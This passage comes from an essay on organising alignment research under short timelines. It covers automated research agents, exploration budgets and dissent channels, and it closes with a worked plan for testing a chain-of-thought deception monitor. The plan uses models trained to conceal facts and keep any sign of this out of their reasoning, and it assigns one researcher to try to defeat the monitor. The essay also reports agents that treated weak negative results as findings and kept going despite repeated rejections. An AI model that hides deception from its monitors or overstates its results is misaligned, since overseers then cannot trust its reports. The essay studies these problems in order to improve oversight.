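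Chen and colleagues then accepted only proposals that another AI model rated as sufficiently surprising. The winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. People can push the agents away from their usual methods, but more novel methods aren't reliably better.

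Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), found another way to increase variety. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Unless each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave five agents different human-written ideas. The experiments used different tasks and models, so it's hard to tell why the results differed.

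In all this work, people had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They first published the report as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

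Agents did much worse when they had to plan the research themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agents did all the engineering and proposed directions close to those the original authors had chosen. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the credits unspent. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Knowing that AI had written the papers and having their own preferred methods may have influenced their judgment, but repeating one experiment with a different model produced nearly all the same failures.

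Choosing between directions may stay difficult to automate because people struggle to judge whether an AI has chosen well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, include this choice among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. They also warn that agents with the same underlying model may make related mistakes, so a hundred agents can agree on a bad direction for the same reason. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about experimental work, which people are fairly good at evaluating, than about conceptual work, which they can often evaluate only by thinking about it. It suggests that automated experimenters could help test automated theorists.

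AI labour shortens a trial once somebody has picked a direction and a test. If agents cut the earlier two-month trial to half a month, an idea with a 10% chance of being good would need more than six months to make up for the time spent on the trial, instead of more than 24. But agents also speed up the main plan, and people still have to check the results of both. A leader should therefore use some of the time saved to have people choose unusual directions and judge the results.

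This evidence also bears on Nesov's argument. Agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs without one. But all the runs drew on published human research, and in a single test on sycophancy, agents without the survey of that research closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Agents may therefore benefit from earlier human research even when an additional human idea doesn't help.

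### People who can notice a failing plan

A team that works on only one direction has little to compare it with. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. The team recalls in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it measured how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct that activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions had to be.

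The team learned far more by testing the features on a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. In 2025 Kramár and his colleagues on the team reported negative results and made the research a lower priority, though they still found the features useful for some purposes. They could learn how the features compared with simpler methods only because somebody was prepared to use those methods.

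Noticing a problem with a research direction may not be enough to make a team change course if it has no other direction to pursue. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues sent their papers for AI review dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they added caveats and kept going in the same direction. People aren't language models, but a human team with no alternative in progress faces a similar temptation, because giving up its plan would leave it with nothing to show. If a colleague has already spent three months on another direction, the team can switch to that work.

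Exploring alternatives takes focus away from the main project. If every researcher spends each Friday on something different and the whole team debates the plan on Monday, the main project loses far more than one day a week. The diary study by Amabile and colleagues suggests that people under pressure need long stretches on one activity. This is a good reason to have a few people explore full-time while the others concentrate on the main project, and to compare the directions on fixed dates. A team of four may be too small for this, but it could ask an outsider to test its main plan twice a year.

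### Rules that protect the budget

Companies and laboratories outside AI safety have long reserved time for exploration. Since 1948, 3M has let technical staff spend about 15% of their time on their own projects. Art Fry used some of that time to develop the Post-it note from a colleague's weak adhesive. The product went on sale across the United States in 1980, about six years after Fry's idea and twelve after the adhesive was invented, which would be much too slow for a team with 18 months.

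Google's founders wrote in 2004 that employees could spend 20% of their time on projects they thought would most benefit the company. They credited this time with early versions of Google News and an advertising product, and said most risky projects fizzled out. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later called it "120% time" because people did it on top of their normal jobs. Reserving a fixed share of time for exploration frees up that time only if managers remove an equal amount of other work.

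Leaders also need to make the share hard to take back. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but Leike said the team still ran short. That promise was for safety research as a whole rather than alternative directions within it, though a promise to fund those directions would have the same weakness. An organisation can write the reserve into its budget in staff, money and computing hours, and require the board to approve any cut.

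Someone other than the main plan's owner should decide how to spend the exploration budget, since each successful alternative could take staff and prestige from that person. The US nuclear weapons laboratories run a somewhat similar programme. They take a few per cent from their projects' budgets, and managers choose exploratory proposals after expert review, usually for no more than three years. The laboratories credit the programme with a far larger share of their patents and papers than of their spending. This comparison favours the programme, since maintaining old weapons isn't meant to produce papers, but the programme shows that an organisation with an urgent mission can sustain such a reserve.

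Alignment organisations offer less evidence about exploration budgets. MIRI offered to fund new ideas in 2018 but reserved no fixed share of its budget for them. No alignment organisation appears to have published results from a formal exploration budget.

A trial should have an end date and a stopping rule before it starts, because its supporters will always see reasons to extend it and its opponents will see reasons to stop it. Similarly, the Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers who follow their curiosity limit the time they spend, then check what they have found on a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks the real goal. It also advises them to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those fail.

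One commenter thought this way of choosing research would discourage major discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton predicting the uses of mechanics before he had invented it. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found some evidence for patience when they compared biologists on long grants that tolerated early failure with similarly accomplished biologists on shorter grants with stricter reviews. The biologists on long grants published more papers that were highly cited, and also more that attracted little notice. The researchers couldn't assign the grants at random, and an organisation expecting dangerous AI within two years can't wait for a second five-year term. But it can still judge theory by a different test from engineering, and give theory a smaller share of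 the budget.

Staff need a way to dissent that doesn't depend on the director's mood. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send written objections to senior officials through a dissent channel whose rules forbid retaliation and require a reply. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell in mid-August, before the withdrawal was complete. The warning had reached senior officials quickly but didn't prevent the collapse. An alignment organisation could set up a similar channel, but also require whoever replies to say what evidence would change the decision, and ask anyone repeating an objection to bring something new.

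Outside funding gives an alternative direction a supporter whom the director can't overrule. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that The Alignment Project had more than £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its contribution had no influence on which projects the fund selected. But outside funding can stop, so an organisation should pay for at least part of its exploration itself. Capacity reported that a second round was expected later in the year, while AISI's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

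### Twenty people with eighteen months

Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers and expects AI companies to automate their own research in about 18 months. Its director wants to build a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags deception. The plan assumes that deceptive models will leave signs of deception in that reasoning.

The board reserves three people and 15% of the computing power for directions that don't need this assumption. The three people account for 54 of the team's 360 person-months, and an outside donor pays one of their salaries. The board gives control of the reserve to Leila, a senior researcher who doesn't work on the monitor and whose pay the director doesn't set. The director can object to her choices in writing but can't reverse them.

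Leila picks two trials. In the first, two people try to detect deception from a model's internal activity. In the second, one person works on a mathematical definition of concealment, which she doesn't expect to finish. Each person writes down what would end their trial.

| Months | The three reserved researchers | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Two on internal activity, one on theory | Leila continues or stops each trial |
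| 4–6 | Surviving trials, or one new idea | The board compares the results with the monitor's |
| 7–12 | The best alternative, if one has passed | The board decides whether it deserves more people |
| 13–18 | No new trials | The team finishes usable work and writes up the rest |

For the first trial, an outside tester trains 20 small models. Ten of them conceal a fact and keep any sign of this out of their written reasoning. The researchers must identify at least eight of the ten by the end of month three, without wrongly flagging more than one honest model. Someone tossing a coin for each model would pass about once in 1,700 attempts. The trial ends after six weeks if the method does no better than asking the models whether they are hiding something. Leila can extend the trial once, by a month, if a specific technical fault has spoiled the test.

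The theorist asks AI systems from two developers to solve three problems she has stated, both with and without her notes. An outside mathematician compares the answers without knowing which ones used the notes. If the notes make no difference by month three, the trial ends and another proposal takes its place.

The director's monitor also takes the first test in month six, on a fresh set of 20 models. If it finds fewer than five of the ten deceptive models and the alternative still meets its target, the board must vote on moving up to five people to the alternative. Before the vote, any member of staff can send a two-page objection to Leila and the board's chair, and the director has ten working days to answer it in writing. The other seventeen researchers keep working on the monitor in the meantime.

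If neither trial passes and no new idea looks promising by month six, two of the three researchers join the monitor team. The third spends the remaining year trying to defeat the monitor. Exploration and this testing then take 30 of the 360 person-months, about 8%. If a new forecast at that point leaves only six months, Leila continues only the trials that can produce results within three, which leaves time to use them.
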